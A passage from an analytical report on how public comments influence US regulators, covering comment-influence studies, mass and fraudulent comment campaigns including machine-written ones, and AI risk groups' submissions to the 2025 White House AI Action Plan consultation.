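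Suppose the nonprofit decided not to comment on a second rule because officials were clearly hostile. If it had made five requests there and won none, its apparent success rate would have fallen to 30 percent and its real one to 10 percent. Suppose also that a large AI company met officials before they proposed the first rule and persuaded them to remove a licensing requirement. The company's score would be zero because it never filed a comment, although it had more effect on the rule than the nonprofit did.

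### What seems to make a comment succeed

The evidence most consistently links rule changes to technical detail in comments. In the Dodd-Frank data, ten more finance or banking terms in a comment were associated with about one more matching word in the final rule. Carpenter and colleagues also cite research on a California workplace safety rule, where officials gave more weight to technical arguments than to the moral and personal ones in individuals' letters. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* (Libgober and Rashin, 2023) starts from the puzzle of why comments would influence regulators, who, unlike politicians, do not need to please voters. One explanation that fits the evidence is that comments help regulators when they contain information the agency lacks.

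The numerical estimate deserves some caution because the analysis does not appear to separate technical content from length. A 60-page comment will usually contain more technical terms than a two-page letter, and also more phrases that could match. A small group would probably gain nothing by filling a letter with jargon.

Carpenter and colleagues found that each legal citation was associated with about 14 more matching words, far more than each technical term was. Shapiro found that agencies answered legal objections in detail but rarely changed the rule because of them. These findings may be compatible, though they seem contradictory at first. An agency that fears a lawsuit has good reason to restate a legal objection carefully and rebut it at length, which would produce matching text without any concession.

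Commenters can threaten an agency politically as well as legally. Acs and Coglianese argue in *Influence by Intimidation* (2023) that lobbyists give agencies information about their political strength as well as about policy. If they are right, a technical comment from a powerful company may succeed partly because officials worry about what the company will do next, and the same comment from a small nonprofit would have less effect.

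Agreement among commenters helps too, but it does not seem to be enough by itself. Haeder and Yackee expected lobbying at the White House to be most effective when groups agreed. They found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. The kind of coalition may matter. According to Grossmann's summary in *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Dwidar found that agencies respond especially to coalitions of organizationally diverse groups. Carpenter and colleagues note, however, that coalitions with greater resources also tend to succeed.

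Agreement among commenters may also explain some of what looks like business power. Yackee and Yackee found that businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of commenters, but in those cases there is often little opposition, and officials take less risk by granting a request that everyone makes. Researchers would need many cases in which businesses openly disagreed to separate the effect of agreement from that of business power.

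An organization's resources affect its influence on rules, because money pays for lawyers, analysts and time to meet officials. A large membership does not seem to substitute for money. In the Dodd-Frank data, nonprofits with more volunteers were no more successful than those with fewer, but this tested the effect of an organization's size, not of how many letters its supporters sent.

The environmental justice movement, which campaigns against the unequal burden of pollution on poor and minority communities, is a useful comparison. For a chapter on the movement, Judge-Lord hand-coded a random sample of 182 rulemakings and found that community groups and tribal governments were among the least likely to get the policy changes they asked for. Change was more likely when public interest law organizations raised environmental justice concerns. The lawyers may have made better arguments or picked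 rules where they had a better chance of winning.

### What carries over to AI risk groups

The finding that seems most likely to apply to AI risk groups is that specific, technically informed requests are valuable. They don't require a large budget. Occupy the SEC found a gap in a complicated rule and proposed a way to close it, much as the volunteer in the invented comment on training thresholds did for the Commerce proposal. But Carpenter and colleagues chose to describe Occupy the SEC because its comment was one of the most successful in a very large collection, so its success doesn't show that activist groups usually succeed.

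Coalitions might also help, particularly if they include organizations that do not normally campaign on AI risk. If MIRI, a cybersecurity association and a group of insurers all asked for the same reporting requirement, officials could not easily dismiss it as the concern of one movement. The request would have to be narrow enough for all of them to support, which would almost certainly rule out a halt to AI development.

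In these studies, successful comments mostly adjusted something an agency already intended to do. For example, the SEC extended a trading restriction to more people and dropped a requirement that credit rating firms track whether certain debts were repaid. This evidence is relevant to MIRI's request for a better-timed reporting interval, but it is almost no help in estimating the chances of a pause or an international treaty.

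Most of the studies also concern binding rules. A request for information on AI usually contains no draft text, so a researcher has no proposal to compare with a final version. A group may still persuade an official with a detailed technical answer, but it can't count on the legal pressure that makes agencies take such detail seriously in a rulemaking.

Finance is also a much more settled field than AI safety. Carpenter and colleagues could measure technical language with a published dictionary of 5,260 finance and banking terms, and banks and their regulators have dealt with one another for decades. Officials who regulate AI may have less experience, which could make them more open to outside experts, including those at AI risk groups. It could equally make them dependent on the companies that build the models and hold the test results. None of these studies tests which effect is stronger.

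Finally, researchers who compare proposed and final rules normally leave out proposals that were never finalized. They would exclude the Commerce reporting rule, which the department appears never to have finished. A company that wanted no reporting requirement would have preferred this outcome to any change it could have won in a final rule.

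## How mass comment campaigns are counted and discounted

Carpenter and colleagues left form letters out of their study. Such letters usually come from a mass comment campaign, in which a group writes a text and its supporters send identical or nearly identical copies. Political scientists have some evidence on whether the number of copies affects the final rule, and lawyers disagree about whether it should.

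### From thousands of letters to one record

The de-duplication software that groups such letters typically breaks each comment into short runs of words and looks for comments that share many of them, as a plagiarism checker does. Suppose an AI risk group writes a 200-word letter asking for stricter reporting by AI developers, and a supporter adds 30 words about her job as a nurse. Her letter still contains nearly all of the original phrases, so the software puts it in the group and can mark the 30 new words for an official to read. If she had rewritten the whole letter in her own words, the software would probably have treated it as a separate comment.

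Agencies differ in what they show the public. The EPA posts one copy of each campaign letter, with the sponsor's name and the number received. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a recent example. When the EPA stopped taking comments on a water protection rule in October 2026, regulations.gov showed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. The EPA had posted 47 campaign records. If campaigns account for all the unposted comments, each record represents about 2,500 letters on average.

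The count of comments received used to be easy to inflate. Anyone who attached a file to a comment could enter the number of people it represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the docket's total. When Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on proposed rules for federal grants, but that docket had 164,654 posted comments. A maintenance order for a single Airbus model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that someone inflated that number, but they have no other explanation.

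The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question from the form on September 4, 2026, but did not correct the old totals. The question had a legitimate use, because it let an organizer submit one file with thousands of signatures and have every signer counted. Such a petition presumably now counts as one submission.

Very large dockets are still rare but are becoming more common. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted 19.77 million posted comments in 62,432 rulemaking dockets. Agencies posted about 46,000 comments a year on average from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few dockets with huge, organized responses drive the totals. The early figures are less reliable because agencies moved to the shared website gradually. The data also leave out agencies with their own systems, such as the Federal Communications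 Commission (FCC).

### What the EPA did with 1,049 campaigns

The EPA has labeled mass comment campaigns since 2012, more consistently than any other agency, so researchers can trace what happened to them. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues examined rules that were important enough for White House review and that the EPA proposed and finalized between 2012 and the end of the Obama administration. Twenty-two of these rules attracted at least one campaign, for a total of 1,049 campaigns. The Clean Power Plan, a climate rule for power plants, accounted for 363 of them. For comparison, the researchers randomly sampled up to 20 comments per rule that companies and other organizations had submitted themselves, 417 in all.

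Half of the campaigns had 285 copies or fewer, but a few very large ones raised the average to 8,083. The letters averaged 227 words and generally asked for a stricter or more lenient rule without offering data or legal arguments.

To measure how seriously the EPA took each comment, the researchers counted how often its response documents cited the comment's docket number. They could do this for 409 campaigns and 311 organizational comments. They then compared each proposed rule with the final one on five points: the number of companies or facilities covered, the number of activities or substances covered, the strictness of the limits, the deadlines, and the reporting requirements. A comment's score was the share of points on which the rule changed in the way the sender had asked.

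| | Campaigns | Organizations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned at least once in the EPA's responses | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of mentions | 3 | 14 |
| Average share of points that matched the request | 26% | 42% |

The EPA rarely ignored a campaign completely, but it engaged much more with organizations' own comments. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for comment length and sender type. Their model predicts 11 mentions for an otherwise typical organizational comment and three for a campaign.

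Sending more copies made no apparent difference. The correlation between a campaign's size and its number of mentions was 0.01, and the correlation with matching changes was just as weak. Longer letters did slightly better, but the model predicts only four mentions for a letter of 1,273 words.

The result on outcomes is less certain. Most organizational comments came from regulated businesses, while environmental groups, labor unions and others who wanted strict rules ran most of the campaigns. When the researchers accounted for this difference and for comment length, the gap between 26 and 42 percent was no longer statistically significant. They also dropped about a third of their observations from that test, mostly because they couldn't identify the sponsor, which made a real difference harder to detect.

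Who sends a comment may matter at least as much as its form. Campaigns sponsored by regulated businesses matched the final rule on 39 percent of points, close to the rate for organizations' own comments. Campaigns sponsored by groups that wanted strict rules matched on only 16 percent. Balla and colleagues had expected the reverse, because Obama's EPA shared many of the environmental groups' aims. Perhaps a sympathetic agency proposes a strict rule at the start, which leaves it more room to loosen the rule than to tighten it.

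The scoring also misses success in preventing a weaker rule. If thousands of people ask for a stricter rule, and their letters stop officials from giving in to industry and weakening the proposal, the final rule will match the proposal and the campaign will score zero. AI risk groups usually want more regulation than governments propose, so this measure could underrate them.

### Who runs the campaigns, and how they might work

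Judge-Lord studied campaigns across many agencies for *Public Pressure*, another chapter of his dissertation. He used methods from plagiarism detection to match millions of comments from 2005 to 2020 with the groups that organized them. Just 100 organizations mobilized over 80 percent of all the comments. Most were public interest groups that lobbied in the same coalitions. Their supporters mostly backed proposals under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump.

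Judge-Lord found few "astroturf" campaigns, in which a company disguises its own lobbying as a spontaneous public response. Almost all of them opposed a large campaign by public interest groups. He concludes that mass campaigns are mainly a way for groups with less inside influence to draw more people into a dispute.

A group needs staff and a mailing list to run a mass comment campaign, which helps explain why a few large organizations dominate. ControlAI's experience suggests that a small team can also generate a lot of mail, but its supporters wrote to elected officials. Letters sent to an agency docket may be less useful.

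In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord criticizes Balla and colleagues for treating technical comments and form letters as alternatives, which Judge-Lord regards as parts of one lobbying effort. For example, the Sierra Club's lawyers might send the EPA a long technical comment while its online campaigners collect thousands of form letters. If the letters persuade officials to take the lawyers seriously, Balla and colleagues would credit the technical comment with any success.

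Judge-Lord therefore grouped commenters into coalitions. For a random sample of rules, he coded by hand whether each coalition got the policy it wanted. He found little evidence that public campaigns directly made a coalition more successful. But members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rulemaking when advocacy groups had mobilized the public, and coalitions that mobilized more members of Congress had more success.

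A campaign might therefore work by persuading a senator to write to the agency. The groups that run most campaigns probably benefit less from this than those two findings suggest, because members of Congress more often side with business-led coalitions. Legislators may also prefer to join a side already likely to win, in which case their support would predict success without causing it.

Still, Judge-Lord's results are more encouraging for PauseAI's strategy than the EPA study. Da Rui and Fournes want letters to show legislators how many voters care, and the results suggest that legislators notice campaigns even when they target an agency. The results don't show that form letters would win over a legislator who opposes AI regulation.

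### Should the number of letters count?

Cynthia Farina, a law professor at Cornell, and her co-authors wrote in 2012 that "rulemaking is not a plebiscite," a phrase Balla and colleagues quote. Epstein, Heidt and Farina made the case more fully in a 2014 paper quoted in *Policy Influence*, describing mass comments as "effectively, votes rather than informational or analytical contributions." They point out that the law requires agencies to decide by reasoned analysis of the facts. Hundreds of thousands of letters that only state a preference therefore have little value to officials, even if the senders are sincere.

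Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that agencies should give more weight to comments about values. Congress often leaves agencies to settle questions that facts alone can't answer. One of her examples is a National Park Service rule that opened some waters to jet skis. Thousands of people had opposed any jet ski access, and she says the agency didn't engage with their objection when it announced the final rule. An agency could engage with such an objection without doing what the majority asked.

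The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule for AI developers raised questions of both fact and value. Technical evidence could show how many companies would pass the computing threshold, but not how large a risk of catastrophe would justify the paperwork, which depends partly on how people weigh safety against cost. On Mendelson's view, letters from worried citizens are relevant to that judgment, though Farina's view implies that further copies of the same letter give officials nothing more they can use.

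Farina's position describes the EPA's practice well, since a campaign's size had no apparent relationship with the agency's response or the final rule, but this doesn't settle what agencies ought to do. Mendelson is also right that officials treat technical comments much more seriously. The EPA doesn't seem to have routinely ignored campaigns, since it mentioned 81 percent of them, but a mention can be very brief and may not engage with the values behind a letter.

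Judge-Lord's figures complicate the case for having agencies count letters. If 100 organizations mobilize most comments, and their supporters tend to favor one party, the total partly measures how good those organizations are at collecting letters. Yet opinion polls seldom cover the questions in a proposed rule, so officials may have no better evidence of what the public thinks. Judge-Lord mentions a suggestion by another scholar, Rauch, to make polls part of the comment process. Polling would resolve the objection about who gets mobilized, though many respondents would never have thought about the rule before.

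Officials are inconsistent about how much weight to give the number of comments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has said that a rough count of letters for and against a rule may show how interested the public is, but that it must base its decision on the facts and the law. In 2015, EPA administrator Gina McCarthy defended an earlier water protection rule in the Senate by saying that the agency had received over a million comments and that 87.1 percent supported the proposal. About 90 percent of the comments had come from campaigns. McCarthy already favored the rule, so the letters can't have done much to persuade her, but she could use them as an argument with senators.

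### Fake names and machine-written letters

If officials or journalists treat the number of comments as a measure of public opinion, people have a reason to inflate it. The FCC received more than 22 million comments in the 2017 proceeding that repealed its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Arbel's 2021 Associated Press report, *New York Attorney General*.

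Broadband for America, an industry group, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments. It hired marketing firms, which copied names and addresses they had already collected and claimed the people listed had agreed to join the campaign. One firm used information stolen in a data breach. According to internal documents, the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted over 7.7 million fake comments supporting net neutrality.

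The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million and change how they run such campaigns. The firms had done similar work elsewhere, including about a million fake comments in other rulemakings, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

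Herz argues in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* that the alarm about comments filed under false names is overblown and comes from a misunderstanding of notice and comment. If officials are supposed to look for good arguments, a false name on a form letter shouldn't change their decision. By his account, only about 800,000 of the net neutrality comments were neither form letters nor computer-written, so an official looking for new arguments could have set aside most of the docket whether or not the senders were real.

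His point is less persuasive when a comment's value depends on who wrote it. If someone falsely claimed to be an engineer who had seen an AI company hide a failed safety test, officials might rely on evidence that didn't exist.

Investigators detected the net neutrality fakes because the comments were crude, as Schneier on Security's *AIs and Fake Comments* (2021) points out. Language models can write thousands of different letters that all sound genuine. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used one to write about 1,000 comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid program, which provides health coverage to people with low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the federal Medicaid website received on the request. In a test Weiss ran, people did no better than chance at telling the machine-written comments from human ones. He told officials about the experiment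 and withdrew the comments.

More recent cases involve companies that advertise AI tools for political campaigns. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, rejected proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing emails through a platform called CiviClick, compared with the handful of comments an agenda item usually draws. *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) reports that people inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote.

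Agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two had sent the emails, and three said they knew nothing about them. CiviClick's chief executive suggested those three might have forgotten, and said AI had not written the campaign's letters. His company had contacted over half a million people, so 20,000 genuine replies would be plausible. The consultant who ran the campaign said almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the fees, and their opposition could have swayed the board without any emails.

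*Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article in the same newspaper, describes the South Coast emails as a flood of fakes, but three denials are too few to establish that. The article also mentions a campaign against clean air rules in the San Francisco Bay Area that sent dozens of comments through a platform called Speak4. Ten residents said they hadn't sent the messages bearing their names. In North Carolina, some people denied sending CiviClick messages supporting a gas pipeline project. These cases are much better evidence that people's names were used without permission than that the messages were written by machine.

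Machine-written letters are harder to de-duplicate, because software that looks for shared phrases won't group letters that are worded differently. They would not necessarily give the sender more influence over an agency, because officials answer comments by issue, and 20,000 differently worded letters that make the same point need only one answer. But staff would spend more time sorting them and could more easily miss a person who had something new to say. A language model could also produce hundreds of detailed technical objections, some of them wrong, and officials would have to check which were significant enough to answer.

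The air board's members are elected officials and appointees, who may pay more attention to the number of comments than EPA staff do. If so, AI-written campaigns would be most effective with politicians, whom AI risk groups also most want to reach with genuine letters.

### Advice to officials

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* reports that a US Senate subcommittee's staff concluded in 2019 that agencies lacked policies for identifying and handling such comments. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that studies agency procedure, adopted Recommendation 2021-1, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*. This nonbinding recommendation advises agencies to treat the three kinds of comment differently.

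For mass comments, ACUS recommends a common de-duplication tool that each agency can adapt. An agency may post a single example of identical letters, but it should count every copy in its published total and explain how people can check that their own letters arrived. Agencies may also invite organizers to send one comment with many signatures. That would save officials work, but organizers who want a high count on regulations.gov now have a reason to prefer separate letters.

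ACUS wants agencies to flag computer-generated comments where they can, or store them separately. People whose names appear on comments they didn't send should be able to have those comments anonymized or removed, even after the comment deadline. An agency that relies on a comment it knows to be computer-generated or falsely attributed should disclose this when it publishes the final rule.

The advice on computer-generated comments is the most outdated. ACUS defines them as comments whose substance comes from software and not from a person, but officials now have no reliable way to tell which of the two it came from. A volunteer might give a chatbot her own argument and ask it to write the letter, or ask it to come up with the argument too, and the two letters could look the same to the agency.

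ACUS took no position on whether agencies should consider the number of comments on each side, so it did not resolve the dispute between Farina and Mendelson. It said that widespread participation, including through mass comments, isn't a problem in itself. Before the final version came out, advocacy groups worried in Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* that the draft might still "denigrate mass-public comments as disruptive." They wanted a clearer distinction between fraud and form letters that people choose to send.

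ACUS is reviewing the subject again. On October 26, 2026, it asked people who have commented on federal rules how well agencies handle comments, with replies due by December 28. National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input* notes that the request mentions "algorithmic tools" but not artificial intelligence specifically.

The European Commission's Better Regulation Toolbox, a handbook for officials who prepare EU policy, tells them to look for coordinated replies to a public consultation and analyze them separately. It also warns them not to present the results of an open consultation as representative of the whole population, because respondents choose to take part. If 5,000 PauseAI supporters sent the Commission the same reply, officials following this guidance would report one campaign with 5,000 participants and analyze the other responses separately.

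## Submissions to US federal consultations on AI

Most federal consultations on AI draw few comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 consultations at ten agencies for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. The White House's 2025 request for ideas on its AI Action Plan has 10,068 published responses. If the collection includes all of them, as seems likely, the other 39 consultations averaged fewer than a hundred comments each.

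The Action Plan request is the easiest case to study because several AI risk groups published their submissions and the White House released the plan about four months after the deadline. Officials did not have to respond to the comments, since it was a request for information.

### Who wrote to the White House

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, accepted responses from February 6 to March 15, 2025, and published them in late April. The White House (2025) said the number of responses reflected "the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI."

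The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the responses. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent 9,313 of them, about 93 percent. Around 95 percent of these concerned AI and copyright, and many focused on artists. More than 90 percent were very short, negative in tone and, in IFP's judgment, without substance. About 40 percent of the individuals gave either no name or an obvious pseudonym.

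IFP also identified 721 responses from organizations. IAPP counts 755, which equals the total number of responses minus the 9,313 IFP attributed to individuals. IFP's count is probably lower by 34 because it kept only the responses it thought most likely to contain policy ideas.

The 721 organizations made 4,784 recommendations, between six and seven each on average. The largest topics included infrastructure, with 1,129 recommendations, and security, with 721. Another 605 dealt with gathering evidence of AI's risks through measures such as standard tests, incident reports and research on how models work. IFP noticed that the companies building the most advanced models tended to avoid the topic of gathering such evidence.

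*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that summarize or predict public comments, reports that individuals' concerns in ordinary rulemakings scatter across many subjects, which dilutes their influence. By contrast, roughly 8,800 people wrote about copyright in response to the Action Plan request, but the plan does not mention copyright, according to IAPP. When President Trump announced the plan, he said that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it inhibits innovation.

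### Letters about AI risk

If 95 percent of individuals wrote about copyright, only about 470 wrote solely about something else. These included people worried about losing control of AI and people worried about jobs, privacy, schools and electricity bills. A few more may have mentioned loss of control in letters mainly about copyright.

PauseAI US does not appear to have publicized a response of its own, though it may have sent one. Its members may also have written under their own names or anonymously, and their letters would be hard to distinguish from those of other worried citizens.

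The published total might also hide a letter campaign. NITRD, the office that put the responses online, says it removed "duplicative or non-responsive submissions" but does not explain what counted as duplicative. If staff removed only repeat submissions from the same person, the effect was small. If they also removed identical letters from different people, a campaign with hundreds of participants could appear as a single letter.

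At least five organizations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI responded: MIRI, ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Policy, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research nonprofit. They make up less than 1 percent of the organizations in IFP's count, but about one recommendation in eight concerned evidence of AI's risks. That category also covers ordinary malfunctions and security breaches, so it is a poor measure of how many organizations mentioned extinction.

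Researchers who summarized the responses could easily miss the AI risk groups. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a language model to give most responses two labels from a list of six outlooks. One label, "Safety Advocate", was for those who gave priority to long-term and catastrophic risks. The paper describes safety advocates as a small, close coalition, but its two examples are companies, Anthropic and Intel. Anthropic wanted the government to require safety tests if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical risks to national security. The 45 responses that the researchers read closely included one from the Center for AI Policy and none from MIRI or ControlAI, so the paper's readers get the case for caution mainly from Anthropic, which builds AI models.

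The labeling instructions may also have led the model to miss some safety advocates. It was told to choose "National Security Hawk" for responses that emphasized American leadership in international competition, and the typical phrases listed for that label included "export controls" and "adversary." A response could have two labels, but a risk group that wrote in the administration's terms might have received two other labels. In an early test, two language models agreed on about 85 percent of the outlooks, which shows that they applied the instructions similarly but not that their labels were correct.

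Carvão and colleagues also discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that read in part, "AI has no place in the future of America." They could have discarded a comment from a volunteer who wrote only that AI must be stopped. Tran and colleagues excluded comments shorter than two pages because, they said, such comments rarely contain anything substantive. This removed more than 10,000 of their 13,698 comments. Most of the excluded comments came from individuals.

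Carvão and colleagues kept 463 responses that expressed strong opposition to AI but contained no detailed proposals. Some respondents asked for a halt to AI development, mostly because of copyright, lost jobs or environmental damage. PauseAI might find allies among them, although their reasons are quite different from its own.

### ControlAI and IAPS

ControlAI's six-page response began by accepting the administration's aims. It said the United States could safely build many kinds of AI, including narrow tools for cancer research and national security. But it warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, might be only two to four years away. ControlAI argued that once AI companies handed their research over to such systems, as they planned to, no company or country would be in control. It wrote that if companies went ahead, "we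 will all be dead," and compared AGI to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

ControlAI wanted Congress to turn the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, into an independent regulator led by commissioners from both parties. The regulator would issue three kinds of license:

- A training license for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer would have to present a plan for managing the risks, including a way to shut the system down.
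- A compute license for cloud companies and data centers able to perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and verify their customers.
- An application license for anyone building a product on a licensed model. The regulator would automatically approve products similar to ones it had already licensed.

The training threshold was one-tenth of that in Commerce's 2024 reporting proposal, and the data center threshold was one-thousandth of the proposal's.

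ControlAI asked the regulator to prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes the environment its developers set for it, or improves other AI systems, even if it falls below these thresholds. Under the proposal, a safety board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. ControlAI also appealed to Trump's reputation as a negotiator by proposing "the biggest deal in human history," in which countries including China would accept American standards for reducing AI risk.

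IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), also dated March 14, has a very different tone and does not mention extinction. It argues that the United States should make its AI trustworthy, keep advanced chips from China and other adversaries, and prepare for rapid changes in what AI can do.

Many of the requests are written as orders that the White House could give to an agency. IAPS wanted NIST, the federal standards institute, to write standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It asked for intelligence agencies to help map AI chip smuggling and for a program to reward people who report export violations. It also wanted NIST to house a federal AI center of excellence that could replace the AI Safety Institute.

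The IAPS response includes worries about control as items on technical lists. It recommended that NIST improve methods for testing whether models deceive people, whether AI agents collude, and whether AI can carry out AI research. ControlAI, by contrast, wanted to ban AI that improves AI.

ControlAI's sources included its own policy plan, *A Narrow Path*, and IAPS's included its own research on locating chips. More than half of the commenters that Tran and colleagues examined cited their own organization at least once. Tran and colleagues also found that civil society organizations included 2.3 times as many citations as businesses in comments of the same length. Judging by their citations, companies don't seem to overwhelm the public record with research, but they have other ways to reach officials, and citation counts don't measure whether anyone looked up the sources.

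### Comparing the requests with the plan

The White House released the plan on July 23, 2025. The table compares the main requests from ControlAI and IAPS with IAPP's account of the plan.

| Request | Sender | The plan, according to IAPP |
|---|---|---|
| A law creating a regulator to license developers | ControlAI | No match; the plan sets no priorities for legislation |
| A ban on superintelligence | ControlAI | No mention |
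| An international deal on AI risk | ControlAI | No mention, although one of three parts covers diplomacy and security |
| Binding safety and security standards | ControlAI | No guardrails on high-risk uses, only further work by NIST |
| Government capacity to assess AI threats | ControlAI | Partial match; the plan supports evaluations of AI |
| NIST standards and evaluations | IAPS | Match |
| Research on how AI works and how to make it reliable | IAPS | Match; the plan supports research to make AI easier to control |
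| Stronger controls on chip exports | IAPS | Match; a top priority |
| Public computing resources for researchers | IAPS | Broad match; agencies are to connect researchers with resources |
| A federal AI center of excellence | IAPS | No mention, although NIST gets similar work |

The match on research is fairly clear. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which breaks policy documents into parts for analysis, lists "Invest in AI Interpretability" as one part of the plan. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

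IAPS's submission matched the plan much better than ControlAI's did, but this doesn't show that IAPS influenced the plan, because many other organizations made most of the same requests. IAPP found that commenters mentioned NIST frequently, and IFP counted 194 recommendations on export controls, most of them for making the controls stronger or more effective. Even the unusual-sounding request for chips that can report their location was a common theme.

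The administration may also have needed no persuading. IAPP concluded that the plan went further on export controls than the comments did, and attributed this to the administration's own priorities. IAPS had chosen requests to suit a policy the president announced in January, so a good match between its requests and the plan partly shows that it read the policy carefully.

In June 2025, separately from the plan, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it within NIST. This was close to the center of excellence that IAPS had proposed, but Commerce could have had many reasons for keeping an office it already ran.

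*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the plan with the responses as a whole using topic modeling, a method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It found that individuals wrote mostly about AI's impact on life, while other senders were more concerned with its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' concerns.

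Their conclusion fits IAPP's account, in which the plan omitted copyright, privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses. But topic modeling detects what a text is about, not which position it takes. ControlAI and Amazon both wrote about security, but only ControlAI wanted AI developers to be licensed. As with IAPS, the match doesn't show whether companies persuaded officials. Carvão and colleagues finished their study in June 2025, before the plan came out, so it can't help answer that question.

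The plan went against some AI risk groups on state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked the federal government to override these laws. Only Congress could fully do that, but the plan told federal agencies to consider limiting AI-related funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. IAPP thought this was about as far as the government could go without legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which defends the states' freedom to legislate, would have been better off if the plan had not addressed state laws.

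### Stating the danger in full or asking for small steps

AI risk groups disagree about how much to say in a submission like this. The table is not conclusive evidence for modesty, because the two submissions differ in several ways. ControlAI's largest requests needed action by Congress or foreign governments, which OSTP did not control, so they would probably have failed even if ControlAI had never mentioned extinction.

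The groups that warned of the gravest danger did not always ask for the strongest measures. ControlAI warned of extinction and asked for sweeping measures, while IAPS did not mention extinction and asked for smaller ones. MIRI warned of extinction but made fairly moderate requests: more expertise in government, continued American technological leadership, coordination with China and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's recommendations to the administration included a demanding rule that all advanced AI systems have off-switches, which it defended partly on the grounds that this would reinforce American leadership.

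MIRI's request for technological leadership matched the plan's central aim. A submission can evidently mention extinction and still match the plan, though the administration had announced this aim before anyone submitted comments.

The main reason to describe the danger is that officials can't weigh a risk nobody has explained to them, and an RFI leaves room to explain it. Large policy requests also make little sense without the danger that motivates them. If ControlAI had justified its licensing system by pointing to fraud or biased hiring software, an official could reasonably have replied that existing agencies deal with those. A group that warned the public about extinction but wrote to the government only about competitiveness might also look evasive, because officials can read its website.

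*Request for Information for a New US AI Action Plan*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, advised more caution, suggesting that people frame safety in ways that would "resonate with the current administration's priorities." The president had given OSTP 180 days to produce a plan, and its staff had thousands of responses to read. Staff members who found extinction far-fetched might have put a response aside before reaching a sensible request about testing.

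The argument over how much to ask for depends largely on how soon AGI will arrive. ControlAI estimated that it would arrive between 2027 and 2029. If that is right, a group that spends several years on standards and feasibility studies may finish too late, and voluntary standards would not stop a company from building a system that nobody could control. If AGI is decades away, there is time to win small measures first and build on them.

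IAPS argued that the government should develop tests and standards before it needs them, so that it has options later. Evidence from better tests might also persuade officials who now dismiss the danger. To prevent smuggling, IAPS wanted a trial registry of AI chips and a study of ways to verify their location. The treaty that MIRI advocates would also require countries to track chips, so officials who built a tracking system to compete with China could later use it to enforce an agreement with China.

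The reasons a group gives can do harm even when its requests are useful. IAPS presented export controls as a way for America to keep its lead. ControlAI sees the race to build AGI as the danger itself, and a submission that treats AI as a contest could encourage officials to support faster development. This objection doesn't apply equally to all small steps, since a group can ask for better tests without saying anything about beating China.

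For an RFI, MIRI's approach seems the most sensible. Explaining the danger takes about a page, and a few requests that the recipient can carry out give a busy official something to use. No study seems to have compared how officials respond to these approaches, so each side is mostly guessing what will persuade them.

### Open models and NIST guidelines in 2024

In February 2024, under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also asked for views on open AI models, whose weights anyone can download. Open models concern AI risk groups because a developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Supporters argue that outsiders can inspect open models, fix their flaws and adapt them.

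Aaronson (2025) studied this consultation in *Talking to a Brick Wall*. NTIA asked some 52 questions, and most people concentrated on one or two. The agency did little to publicize the request, and most respondents had a direct stake in the subject, such as engineers, artists and companies. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted 326 comments, including 241 from individuals, a third of whom were anonymous.

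According to Aaronson, NTIA's July 2024 report contained no details about the public response. She concluded that officials saw their job as informing the public and soliciting comments, and did not really engage with what people told them.

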